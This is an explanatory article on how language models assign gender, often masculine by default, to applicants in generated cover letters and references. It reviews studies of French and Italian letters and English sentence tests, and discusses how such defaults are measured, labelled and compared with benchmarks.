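# Assumed gender and other demographic defaults in job application texts written by language models

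## What does it mean for a model to assume an applicant's gender?

Many job seekers now use language models, through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to draft cover letters, résumés and references. *Probing social bias in labor market text generation by ChatGPT* examines this practice with real job advertisements. The request often leaves out who the applicant is, but the generated text may still give the applicant a gender, and sometimes an age, a background or a career. A default is an attribute that a model gives a person when the user has not stated it.

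In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot for a job application template for a warehouse supervisor post, without giving a name or gender. The chatbot starts the template with a short profile of a dependable team leader, writing that "he" has eight years in logistics and that "his experience" includes training new staff. Nothing in the request called for "he" or "his". Another model might write "she" or "they", or leave a blank for the name and avoid pronouns.

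Saying that a model "assumes" an applicant's gender describes the text it writes, not a belief inside the program. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked eight models about the same 22 jobs and household tasks in two ways. When asked outright who usually does a task, the models gave answers that fairly closely matched a survey of 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. When asked for a film, a podcast or a short video about a person doing the task, six of the eight models shifted significantly towards men, most clearly in local languages such as Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. A model can therefore give a balanced answer about who usually teaches and still make the teacher a man when it writes about one.

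### Where gender enters a text

An English cover letter usually gives no sign of the applicant's gender until the signature, since a sentence like "I am writing to apply for the position" fits anyone. GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, an article by the Edinburgh researcher Jacqueline Rowe, illustrates this with a test of stereotypes for which Rowe and colleagues needed pairs of sentences that differ only in the speaker's gender. "I vacuumed the entire house" is the same whether a man or a woman says it, so the English pairs end in "he said" or "she said". Polish doesn't need this addition because a man says "odkurzyłem" for "I vacuumed" and a woman says "odkurzyłam".

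English texts in the third person, such as a reference, a short biography for a company website or a form in which an employer describes a candidate, have to refer to the applicant repeatedly, and the easiest words for that are "he" and "she". But English doesn't require either, and a reference letter could use "they" or "the applicant" instead. *ProText* (2026), a set of texts for measuring how models handle gender, includes a first-person post about a partner called Parker who wants to go skydiving. A GPT model retold the post in the third person as a dilemma facing "an individual" and "their partner".

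Invented names are easier to overlook than pronouns. A sample résumé needs a name, and "James Carter" or "Emily Walker" gives the applicant a gender without a single pronoun. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), Chen, Zhan and colleagues asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in a given job, including the person's full name, and used a program to infer the character's gender from the name alone. They avoided pronouns partly because some of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns for the main character. The program matched their hand labels on 98.77% of 3,000 stories. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of models for hiring in India, the invented names depended heavily on the job. Women's names were rare among orthopaedic surgeons and predominated among obstetricians and gynaecologists. An employer who asks a model for a few sample candidates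 to put in a training manual gets the same pattern.

In French and Italian, word endings can reveal the writer's gender even in the first person. *Évaluation automatique des biais de genre dans des modèles de langue auto-régressifs* (Ducel, Névéol and Fort, 2024) includes a letter that the model BLOOM wrote from a gender-neutral opening, in which the writer has a hairdressing diploma and is looking for work. BLOOM described an applicant who had worked as a "coiffeuse" and was "minutieuse", "organisée" and "motivée". These are all feminine gender markers, meaning words or endings that reveal gender. The masculine forms are "coiffeur", "minutieux", "organisé" and "motivé". The letter also uses "dynamique", which is the same for men and women. This letter was an exception to the general pattern, since masculine texts outnumbered feminine ones two to one in French and eight to one in Italian.

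A careful writer can avoid marking the applicant's gender in French. "Je possède un diplôme" (I hold a degree) has no gender marker, while "je suis diplômé" or "diplômée" (I am a graduate) has one, at least in writing. But this takes some planning in every sentence, and a text written without it will usually include a marker before long.

### Grammatical gender and the masculine generic

Linguists say that a language has grammatical gender when its nouns fall into classes, other words such as articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun, and the classes match sex to a considerable degree. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition to sort languages by how much they reveal about a person's gender. French and German mark gender on most nouns for people, as in "l'enseignant" and "l'enseignante" for a male and a female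 teacher. English is what the paper calls a natural gender language. "Teacher" fits anyone, and gender appears only with the pronoun. In Finnish and Turkish even the pronoun is neutral (Finnish "hän" covers both "he" and "she"), so even a long Finnish reference may not reveal whether its subject is a man or a woman.

Languages that mark gender need a form for people whose gender is unknown, and speakers usually use the masculine. This use, called the masculine generic, also covers mixed groups. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) gives the example "un athlète doit s'entrainer régulièrement" (an athlete must train regularly), which is meant to include women. It contrasts this with the specific masculine, as in "cet étudiant" (this student), where the writer has one male student in mind. An old-fashioned English counterpart of the generic is the "he" in "the reader may skip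 this chapter if he wishes".

According to Gygax and colleagues, French grammarians of the 17th century made the masculine dominant because they thought men nobler, and before that writers quite commonly named both sexes, as in "les auteurs et autrices". English writers had used singular "they" for centuries before 19th-century grammarians called for "he" instead. The masculine generic also doesn't work very well as a neutral form. In experiments that Doyen and Todirascu review, French and German readers who met a masculine plural mostly pictured men, even for jobs that people associate with women.

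A masculine ending in a French letter is harder to interpret than "he" in an English reference. In a template for nobody in particular, "je suis motivé" might just be the conventional form, which the user is supposed to adapt. Models follow this convention elsewhere. Doyen and Todirascu gave six models ordinary French questions that mentioned no specific person, and about 28% of the replies contained masculine generics, rising to about 79% when the question already contained one. But convention is a weaker explanation in a cover letter, where "je" refers to one person. An employer will read "motivé" as describing a man, so a woman who sends the text unchanged has described herself as one.

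### Default, stereotype and different treatment

Discussions of "gender bias" in models often run together three things that can occur separately:

- A default: asked to write about an applicant of unstated gender, the model writes "he", whatever the job.
- An occupational stereotype: the model writes "she" for the nurse and "he" for the mechanic.
- Different treatment once gender is known: given the same record, the model calls Joseph a leader and Kelly a pleasure to work with.

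de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, separated the default from the stereotype with a thought experiment. Imagine a program that gives every profession a male pronoun. It has no stereotypes at all, since it treats nurses and mechanics alike, and yet it describes a world in which only men work. They called an overall preference of this kind "skew". The reverse case is just as easy to construct. A program that writes "she" for every nurse and "he" for every mechanic, and gets equal numbers of each, produces as many women as men. It has no overall default, but its stereotype could hardly be stronger.

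Real models are less consistent than the always-male program, but some come close. *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (2020) found that one early model favoured male names for every occupation tested, even those it linked most closely with women. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models that read images, using pictures of hairdressers whose gender was unclear. When forced to choose, the models answered "male" 88 to 97% of the time, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women and a stereotype would have pushed the answers the other way. Most of these models showed the default only when they had to choose. When asked an open question about what the person was doing, they avoided gender almost entirely.

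A default can also be feminine. Women were the main characters in roughly 65 to 80% of the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, but the stories still reflected stereotypes about jobs. When the researchers ranked 106 jobs from most male to most female, the order in the stories resembled people's ratings of which jobs seem masculine or feminine, more so than it resembled the actual workforce. Including more women had moved every job towards the female end without changing the order much. A reader needs both the overall share of women and the ranking to see that the default changed while the stereotype remained.

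Treating applicants differently by gender is separate from assuming their gender, because it begins only when the model has been told the gender. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT for reference letters for two 22-year-old students, Kelly, "female", and Joseph, "male". ChatGPT called Kelly a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph a "natural leader". The problem has persisted in later models. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work history, education and skills, and had five models estimate a salary for each. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1 to 3%.

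Part of that gap came from wording. The male résumés also had adjectives like "decisive" and the female ones adjectives like "empathetic", so Keita and colleagues ran a smaller test on 300 résumés with the same adjectives in both versions. When the models played an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models. When they played a senior expert, this happened in only one. Keita and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher marks. The gender a model assumes by default doesn't show whether it treats men and women differently. A model that always writes "they" about an unknown applicant could still offer Emily less than Ryan.

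Misgendering means giving a person a gender that contradicts the one stated in the prompt. If the user writes that the applicant is a woman and the reference uses "he", anyone can check the error against the prompt. With a default, the prompt contains nothing to contradict. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) makes the same distinction in its instructions for grading summaries, which include a separate check for any assumption about gender "without evidence from the TRANSCRIPT". By that standard, "he" is still a default even if the applicant for the warehouse job happens to be a man.

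### How a model comes to write "he"

A language model writes a text one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time, starting from the prompt, the text the user has typed in. Suppose the draft so far reads "The applicant has led a team of twelve, and". The model computes a probability for every possible next piece, including "he", "she" and "they". The software selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If it selects "he", that word becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so a reference that starts with "he" tends to keep using it.

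The probabilities come from training. Developers first collect a training corpus, an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. They then adjust the model's internal settings until it predicts each next piece of this text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Most of the models that Ducel and colleagues tested were base models, so the researchers prompted them with the opening lines of a letter ("I think I match your offer because...") instead of asking them to write one.

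Developers turn a base model into an assistant through a further stage called post-training. They train the model on pairs of requests and good answers, then reward the kinds of answers people prefer. Post-training uses far less text than the first stage, but it shapes how the model answers, and developers have much more control over it. A default in a chatbot's reference letter could come from either stage or both.

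The usual explanation for why a model writes "he" is that its training text does. GENDER.ED gives a typical version, in which the data describe doctors more often as men and nurses usually as women, and the models reproduce the pattern. This hypothesis is plausible and may well be mostly right, but there is already evidence against its simplest form.

Links between single words and gender may not fully explain why models assume one. Catarina Belém and colleagues tested 28 models on English sentences that read equally well with "he" or "she" and whose other words had almost no link to either pronoun in the training text, as Belém describes in AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024). All 28 still showed a preference, which they should not have done if they simply copied such links. Most favoured "We appreciate that he's here" over the version with "she".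 A general surplus of "he" in the training text might explain that result, but not why models favoured "she" with "plans adventurous vacations every year". Perhaps the models pick up on whole phrases or situations, which a count of single words would miss.

The mostly female casts that Chen and colleagues found are also hard to explain if the corpus is full of men. They suspect that post-training is the cause, and point out that 82% of stories from GPT-2 XL, an older model from before developers did much post-training, had a male lead. But GPT-2 XL also differs from today's models in size and training text, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Kazemi and colleagues, however, note that the share of men in their generated scripts was close to the roughly 75% that researchers have counted in film and television. That fits the hypothesis, but it is only a resemblance, since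 they compared the scripts with studies of films and not with the models' training text.

A better test is to change the training text and see whether the default changes. de Vassimon Manela and colleagues did this with BERT, a 2018 model. They gave one copy extra training on ordinary sentences, and another copy the same sentences plus duplicates with the genders swapped. The second copy showed less skew and less stereotype than the first. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and filling in one missing pronoun is a much simpler task than writing a whole reference.

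## How can one tell which gender a model assumes?

A single letter reveals little about a model's default, since the same request can produce "he" on one attempt and "she" on the next. Researchers therefore collect many texts and look at the proportions, in five steps:

1. Write a prompt that contains no clue to the applicant's gender.
2. Repeat it for many occupations, changing nothing else.
3. Generate many texts for each occupation.
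4. Label every text masculine, feminine, neutral (no sign of gender) or ambiguous (as many masculine signs as feminine ones).
5. Compare the shares with a stated standard, such as equal numbers of men and women.

### Writing the prompts and collecting the texts

In French, the prompt must not contain gender markers. Ducel and colleagues used openings such as "Je possède un diplôme de coiffure" (I hold a diploma in hairdressing), which name the field rather than the job. They took 203 fields from official French lists and 55 from an Italian one, and had each model write 24 letters per field.

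It also helps if the prompt doesn't look like a test. Chen and colleagues asked for stories partly because they worried that a puzzle about an ambiguous pronoun might reveal what they were looking for, and that a model could adapt its answers. They requested 75 stories per job from each model, each in a new conversation so that one story couldn't influence the next.

The gender a model assumes also depends on its settings. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. The model they tested assumed a woman less often at higher temperatures, so two studies of the same model can disagree just because they used different settings.

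Some of the texts will be useless. When Ducel and colleagues checked 100 letters from the smallest model they tested, 38 were off topic, about the wrong field or not really letters. Such texts often contain no gender markers and so count as neutral, which makes a weak model seem better at avoiding gender assumptions than it is.

### Labelling the texts

Counting pronouns works reasonably well for labelling the gender in a short biography, but it fails for a cover letter, where the applicant is "I" throughout. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, called a text male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and dropped texts that had none. Gadhia and colleagues rejected pronoun counting because 15.9% of the stories they used to check their labels were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. The same would be true of nearly all English cover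 letters.

Pronouns can mislead in the third person too. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, examined the common shortcut of looking only at the first pronoun a model writes. Two of the researchers labelled 2,400 texts by hand. They found that the shortcut missed wrong pronouns later in the text and counted pronouns that referred to people other than the subject. The same confusion can arise in a reference letter that mentions the applicant's manager.

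Three other methods avoid at least some of these problems:

| Method | What it reads | Measured accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical markers (Ducel and colleagues) | Words that describe "I" | 92.8% of 600 French letters, 96% of 200 Italian letters | Needs a language that marks gender |
| Names (Chen and colleagues) | The main character's name | 98.77% of 3,000 stories | Needs a name |
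| Classifier model (Gadhia and colleagues) | The whole text | 90.5% of 9,600 stories | May have stereotypes of its own |

The marker program for French looks for nouns, adjectives and participles that refer to the letter's "je". Its list of 7,230 nouns for people includes "boulanger" (baker) but not "table", which is grammatically feminine. A word with the same form for both genders counts only after a gendered article, as in "une journaliste". The program labels each letter by the majority of its markers. It recognised 97% of the neutral letters, 92% of the masculine ones and 93% of the feminine ones, but only 11 of the 18 ambiguous ones. In Italian, it found all 26 feminine letters but missed about 7% of the masculine ones, so it slightly understates a masculine default.

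Names gave the highest figure, but the conditions were favourable. Every story had to include a name, and Chen and colleagues left out names that the program rated as almost equally likely to be male or female. A cover letter that ends with "[Your Name]" has no name to classify. The gender associated with a name can also vary by country. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States.

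Gadhia and colleagues used a second language model to label each story "male", "female" or "none". They checked this classifier on stories whose prompts stated the gender. It chose the stated gender for 90.5%, "none" for 4.0% and the other gender for 5.5%. Some of these mismatches may come from the model that wrote the stories, which could have written about a man when the prompt said "female". A more serious risk is that a classifier might label a story "female" because of the word "nurse" alone, and so add a stereotype that the text didn't contain. The check can't rule this out, since it included no stories about people of unstated gender.

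The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because each was measured on different texts and with a different definition of the right answer. Even two human annotators disagreed on three of the 20 Italian letters they both labelled.

### From labels to numbers

Suppose a model writes 240 letters, of which 101 are masculine, 48 feminine, 84 neutral and 7 ambiguous. These are roughly the proportions that Ducel and colleagues found in French. The masculine share is 42% and the feminine share is 20%, so the gender gap (masculine minus feminine) is 22 percentage points.

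Another 240 letters would give a somewhat different gap. If m and f are the two shares and n is the number of letters, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[(m + f − (m − f)²) / n]

With these numbers, the margin of error is 1.96 × √[(0.421 + 0.200 − 0.049) / 240] = 0.096, or about 10 points either way. The true gap is probably between 12 and 32 points, so this model clearly favours the masculine.

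With 24 letters in the same proportions, the margin is about 30 points, so the range runs from −8 to 52. These letters would be compatible with a large masculine default or a slight feminine one. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take almost 900 letters.

Ducel and colleagues collected 24 letters per field from each model, which is far too few to establish a gender gap for one model and one occupation, such as bakers. Pooling their six French models gives about 130 letters per field and a margin of error of roughly 13 points. That is enough to separate hairdressing from masonry, but not neighbours in a ranking of 203 fields.

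The formula also assumes that every letter is an independent draw. Letters about the same occupation tend to resemble each other, so 240 letters about ten occupations contain less information than 240 letters about 240 different occupations. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites work by Miller in which the margin more than tripled after allowing for repeated sampling of the same item.

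The gap also depends on whether neutral and ambiguous letters are counted. Without them, 101 of the remaining 149 letters are masculine, and the gap rises from 22 to 36 points. Lum and colleagues leave them out but Ducel and colleagues don't, so their gaps can't be compared directly.

For a whole list of occupations, Lum and colleagues use three averages:

- Skew, the overall preference for one gender, is the average gap.
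- Neutrality is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. Despite the name, a higher value means less balance.
- Stereotype is the average share of texts with the expected gender for the job, minus the share with the other gender.

A model that writes only female nurses and only male mechanics has a skew of 0 but a neutrality of 1, the worst possible score. Small samples inflate neutrality because chance differences in either direction add to it. With 30 texts per occupation, the number that Lum and colleagues collected from some models, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.14.

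For each occupation, Chen and colleagues subtract the benchmark's share of men from the model's, then average the differences. GPT-4o scored −0.19 against US labour statistics, so the share of men in its stories was, on average across occupations, 19 percentage points lower than in the workforce. Here too, an excess of men in one job can cancel a shortage in another.

An odds ratio compares two models, or one model before and after training. The odds of a woman are the number of women divided by the number of men. If a model writes 40 women and 60 men before training, the odds are 0.67. If it writes 60 women and 40 men afterwards, they are 1.5, and the odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25. A value of 1 would mean no change. Gadhia and colleagues use odds ratios so they can adjust for occupation and temperature, though they have to leave out stories labelled "none". Odds ratios are easy to overinterpret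 because the same value can mean a large or small change in the share of women. A value of 2 means a rise from 50% to 67% in a balanced job, but only from 5% to about 10% in a job where the model almost always writes men.

Measuring the misgendering rate requires prompts that state a gender, so Ducel and colleagues replaced "Je possède un diplôme" with "Je suis diplômé" or "Je suis diplômée". They counted a letter as an error if it was mainly in the other gender or ambiguous (evenly mixed), but not if it was neutral. If 100 letters from feminine prompts include 12 masculine and 3 ambiguous ones, the rate is 15%.

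### Equal shares, labour statistics or no gender?

Whether a gap of 22 points is too large depends on what it is compared with. Researchers use three standards: equal numbers of men and women, the share of each in the actual workforce, and no gender at all.

The three standards can give very different results for nursing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses US statistics in which 90% of nurses are women. Suppose one model writes 90 feminine and 10 masculine letters for nurses. It matches the workforce exactly but is far from equal shares, with a gap of −80 points. A second model writes 50 of each. Its shares are equal, but its share of men is 40 points higher than in the labour statistics. Both models fail the third standard completely, because every letter assumes a gender. A third model that writes 100 neutral letters passes it. Its gap is also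 zero, but it has no masculine or feminine letters to compare with the workforce.

Ducel and colleagues reject labour statistics as a target. They argue that these figures are a result of discrimination, and that a model shouldn't infer anyone's gender from a job. In their view, a fair model would use few gender markers, or as many masculine as feminine ones. Gadhia and colleagues compare their stories with US labour statistics, but call the statistics a reference point, not a goal.

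The case for matching labour statistics is stronger when the texts are supposed to represent a workforce. A company that asks for 200 invented employees to test its payroll software may well want a realistic mix. The case is much weaker for a letter that one person will sign. If nine in ten nurses are women, a model that writes "she" for nine in ten nurses will be right about a randomly chosen nurse 82% of the time. Always writing "she" would be right 90% of the time, but wrong about every man. Using "he" and "she" equally often would be right half the time. A letter that doesn't indicate gender can't get it wrong, so this seems the best standard for job applications, at least in English, where gender is easy to leave out. It would be an odd standard for stories, since most fictional characters have a gender.

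### What a binary measure misses

Many of these measures have categories only for men and women. Labour statistics use these two, and a program that infers gender from names places every name somewhere between them. This hides non-binary people and can also distort the result for everyone else. If a model writes "they" in 90 references and "he" in ten, researchers who drop the texts without "he" or "she" will report that the model writes only about men. A label for ambiguous texts helps a little, but as Ducel and colleagues point out, a letter that mixes masculine and feminine endings could be a mistake or the deliberate style of a non-binary writer.

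*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) covers eleven groups of pronouns, including newer ones such as "xe" and "thon". In one test, a model continues sentences like "My friend is a doctor" and is scored on how close its pronouns come to equal shares. A model that always wrote "he" would score about 0.1 out of 1, and one that used "he" and "she" equally often would score about 0.6. A perfect score would require "thon" as often as "she", which few people would want in a reference letter. The test also leaves out singular "they", the most common English pronoun that assumes no gender, because models use it so often that it would dominate the results.

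*ProText*, by contrast, accepts "they", or no pronoun at all, as correct. One hundred native speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote its 640 English texts. Each is about a person with a specified name, job, title or family role, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. A researcher asks a model to rewrite or summarise a text, then compares the result with the original. Adding a gendered pronoun counts as "gendering", and changing the person's gender counts as misgendering.

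In a trial, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the texts as journalism or comedy. They changed an existing "he" or "she" in less than 5% of cases. When the original had "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. When the noun suggested neither gender, they chose "he" more often than "she". Gemini turned a social worker into a "nice lady". It also misread a singular "they" for a neighbour, Mr. Jackson, as plural and wrote about "the Jacksons".

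This resembles a manager pasting in notes about a colleague and asking for a polished reference. It is less informative about letters that a model writes from scratch. The texts are also short, at 66 words on average, though much longer than the single sentences that most earlier tests used.

### Do sentence tests predict what a model will write?

Collecting and labelling thousands of letters is slow, so many researchers use tests made of single sentences. One of the best known is WinoBias, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2018. A typical item is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and the model has to identify who "he" refers to. The answer is the physician, whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". The test has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. In half of them the pronoun matches the gender stereotype for the correct person's occupation, and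 in the other half it doesn't. A model passes if it is equally accurate on both halves. The three programs that Zhao and colleagues tested scored 21.1 points higher, on average, when the pronoun matched the stereotype.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test, Winogender, which has 720 sentences and includes versions with singular "they". Both tests are old for the field but still in use, for example in *The Confidence Trap* (2026).

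WinoBias measures occupational stereotypes, not the gender a model assumes by default. Its test sentences already contain a pronoun, so the model never has to choose one. A model that wrote about every applicant as a man could still pass. Zhao and colleagues note that the test can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias. Tests built around occupations would also miss the preferences for "he" or "she" that AIhub reported in sentences without stereotyped words.

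Sentence tests don't agree very well with each other either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applied two of them, Winogender and StereoSet, to 16 reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. Six showed no clear bias on Winogender, but three of those preferred stereotypes on StereoSet. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.38, which could easily be due to chance. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of the individual decisions on Winogender.

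Other evidence suggests that results can be quite stable within one kind of task. When *Bias after Prompting* (2025) gave models various worked examples before the Winogender sentences, their bias still correlated at 0.9 or higher with their original bias. But both measurements came from pronoun puzzles, so they don't show whether a model's answers to the puzzles predict the gender it assumes in a letter.

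Subramonian and colleagues made two matching versions of each of three misgendering tests. One version checked which pronoun a model gave the highest probability in a gap, and the other let the model write freely. The two versions gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases. The correlation between them was close to zero on one test and moderate on another.

Another approach is to change a model's test score and see whether its writing changes too. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) trained three models that respond to speech to choose particular answers on a multiple-choice bias test, such as those that go against stereotypes. The models became almost perfect on that test, but the training carried over only partly to a second one. One model trained to give neutral answers often replied "None of the above" on the second test, apparently because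 it had learned to avoid the options. In longer answers, including career advice and promotion decisions, the effects were inconsistent and sometimes the opposite of what the training aimed for. These models could hear whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman, so the experiment tested whether they treated the two differently, not which gender they assumed by default. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a high score on a multiple-choice test.

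Lum and colleagues made the most direct comparison between sentence tests and realistic tasks. Their sentence tests were WinoBias and a test of whether a male or female word is more likely after a phrase like "accountant is". The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary product users, and short exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of the model Llama 2, the middle one looked least biased on every sentence test, but in only two of nine comparisons on the realistic tasks. Picking a model at random would have identified the least biased one in about three. Four versions of Google's PaLM showed a similar pattern.

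Lum and colleagues tested only seven models from two families, all now several years old, and a larger study might find a weak relationship. But they also found that results on one realistic task, such as writing bedtime stories, hardly predicted results on another, such as writing user profiles. These tasks may not predict what a model assumes in cover letters either, so the only safe way to find out is to have it write some.

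## How strong is the masculine default in French and Italian?

Ducel and colleagues had seven models write cover letters from prompts that gave no clue to the applicant's gender. Of the 26,694 French letters, 42.1% were masculine, 20.1% feminine, 35% neutral and 2.8% ambiguous. Of the 2,505 Italian letters, 50% were masculine and 6.1% feminine. Masculine letters therefore outnumbered feminine ones by about two to one in French and eight to one in Italian.

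The journal version of the study, *You'll be a nurse, my son!* (Ducel, Névéol and Fort, 2024), gives the same ratios but puts the number of Italian letters at over 4,100. The extra letters probably come from a test with gendered Italian openings, which the researchers ran after submitting the conference version.

All seven models are old and small by current standards. They date from 2021 to 2023, and the largest has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

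### Differences between models

The averages depend heavily on two models. Over 74% of the letters by Vigogne, a French assistant built on Meta's LLaMA, were masculine and 4.8% were feminine, a gender gap of about 70 percentage points. The multilingual base model xglm was at the other extreme, with a gap of 1 point in French, and wrote neutral letters more often than any other kind. The remaining French models, gpt2-fr and three sizes of BLOOM, averaged 39.4% masculine and 24.6% feminine.

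The six French models contributed roughly equal numbers of letters, so Vigogne alone accounts for more than half of the overall gap. Without it, the average gap would be about 12 points instead of 22.

Only two models, Cerbero and xglm, wrote in Italian. Of the letters by Cerbero, an assistant built on a Mistral model, 76.6% were masculine and 5.8% were feminine, a gap of 71 points. The gap for xglm was 14 points, and 72.5% of its letters were neutral.

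This makes the contrast between "two to one" and "eight to one" misleading. Half of the Italian letters came from an assistant with a gap of around 70 points, but only a sixth of the French ones did. A French set with equal numbers of letters from xglm and Vigogne would have a gap of about 35 points, which is not far from the 44 points in Italian. The default may still be somewhat stronger in Italian, since xglm's gap was wider there, but that comparison uses only one model, and the Italian occupations were different from the French ones.

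Poor writing doesn't explain the differences between models. In a manual check, 6% of xglm's letters and 4% of Vigogne's were off topic or not really letters, compared with 16% to 38% for the other French models. Yet xglm had the smallest gap and Vigogne had the largest.

Vigogne and Cerbero are also the only two of the seven with post-training, so post-training might have strengthened the default. This experiment can't show whether it did, because Ducel and colleagues didn't test the LLaMA and Mistral base models.

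### Differences between occupations

Masculine letters outnumbered feminine ones in 169 of the 203 French fields. The gaps varied widely:

| Field | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and spacecraft mechanics | 62.2 |
| Masonry | 54.6 |
| Accounting | 24.0 |
| School teaching | 14.9 |
| Medicine | 14.1 |
| General nursing | −14.5 |
| Accounting secretary work | −19.5 |
| Hairdressing | −20.6 |
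| Paediatric nursing | −32.1 |

Ducel and colleagues observe that the feminine fields mostly involve appearance, children or care, while the masculine ones mostly involve physical strength, manual work or technical skill. The kind of job seems to matter as well as the field. Letters about accounting leaned masculine by 24 points, while those about accounting secretary work leaned feminine by almost 20.

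A few fields appear in the list more than once under slightly different wording, and the differences between their scores give a rough idea of how noisy the ranking is. The three entries for translation and interpreting scored 0, −2.4 and −3.2, and two entries for the same area of scientific research scored 34.3 and 27.7. These differences are much smaller than the 75 points between masonry and hairdressing.

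The texts reflect occupational stereotypes, but they also default to the masculine overall. Paediatric nursing had the strongest feminine lean of any field, at 32.1 points, but 66 fields had a stronger masculine lean.

In Italian, all 55 fields leaned masculine. The gap was smallest for hairdressing and beauty treatments (13.1 points), hospital services (15.6) and libraries and archives (16.7), and largest for vehicle repair (71.4). The order resembles the French one, but the fields lean more masculine overall. With about 46 letters per field, the margin of error is around 18 points, so the Italian ranking is rough.

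### Which words make a letter feminine?

A few words can determine a letter's gender label, as in BLOOM's hairdressing letter. It begins "j'ai travaillé dans plusieurs salons de coiffure" (I have worked in several hair salons), which doesn't reveal the applicant's gender because a past participle after "avoir" doesn't agree with the subject. The next words, "en tant que coiffeuse" (as a hairdresser), identify the applicant as a woman, though the sentence would have been complete without them.

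The next sentence contains the feminine noun "une expérience" and the masculine noun "mes clients", but neither describes the writer, so neither counts as a gender marker. The other three feminine markers, "minutieuse", "organisée" and "motivée", follow in a list of personal qualities.

The word "clients" is a masculine generic, since a salon's customers presumably include women. In adjacent sentences, BLOOM used this conventional masculine for the customers and a feminine form for a hairdresser, though the gender of both was unknown.

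### When the prompt states a gender

For their misgendering test, Ducel and colleagues used not only "diplômé" and "diplômée" in the opening but also two inclusive spellings that cover both, "diplômé(e)" and "diplômé·e". This gave another 26,693 French letters:

| Opening | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diplômé | 60.2% | 7.9% | 29.8% | 2.1% |
| diplômée | 13.6% | 50.9% | 30.8% | 4.6% |
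| diplômé(e) | 33.4% | 10.5% | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| diplômé·e | 36.8% | 14.7% | 45.5% | 2.9% |

The misgendering rate was 10% after masculine openings such as "diplômé" and 18% after feminine ones such as "diplômée", counting ambiguous letters as errors.

The errors followed the same stereotypes as before. After feminine openings, the error rate reached 52% for driving construction machinery and 47% for car bodywork repair. After masculine openings, it reached 42% for beauty work and 39% for paediatric nursing. Each figure is a rough estimate from only about 33 letters.

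Some of the misgendering is just poor writing. The smallest BLOOM model, which also wrote the most useless letters, had the highest rate at 22%. xglm had the lowest at 4%, partly because letters without gender markers can't contain this error. But a model that lost track of the gender should err about equally often in both directions, and women were misgendered 8 percentage points more often than men. That gap is better evidence of a masculine preference, although a few of the extra errors could be a forgotten final "e", a common slip in written French.

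The inclusive spellings raised the neutral share from 35% to about half, but the gender gap stayed at 22 to 23 points, almost the same as with neutral openings. Among the letters that weren't neutral, masculine ones outnumbered feminine ones by about three to one after "diplômé(e)" and 2.5 to one after "diplômé·e".

In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry in later models. They tested nine models, mostly from 2024, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral. Each model completed sentences that stated the person's gender, such as "la farmacista è considerata" (the pharmacist, a woman, is considered) in Italian or "she is a nurse and she aspires to" in English. Two annotators labelled 4,500 of the completions by hand.

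No masculine subject changed gender in French or Italian. In Italian, 9% of feminine subjects and 25% of neutral ones changed, about nine times in ten to the masculine. (The article's text also gives an Italian total of 36.6%, which doesn't fit these figures.) In English, the rates were close to 0% for "she" and 2% for "they". Some neutral Italian prompts used spellings such as "avvocat*" for a lawyer of any gender. These are probably rare in the models' training data, so the 25% may partly reflect unfamiliar text.

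This study also tested four models both with and without post-training, a comparison that was missing for Vigogne and Cerbero. With post-training, the rate for feminine Italian subjects rose from 2% to 25% for Mistral 7B, from 7% to 18% for the smaller Llama, and from 2% to 6% for the larger one, but fell from 7% to 0% for Gemma. Since there were only about 80 texts per model and gender, the smaller changes could be chance. Casula and colleagues suspect that developers do post-training mostly in English, with side effects in other languages.

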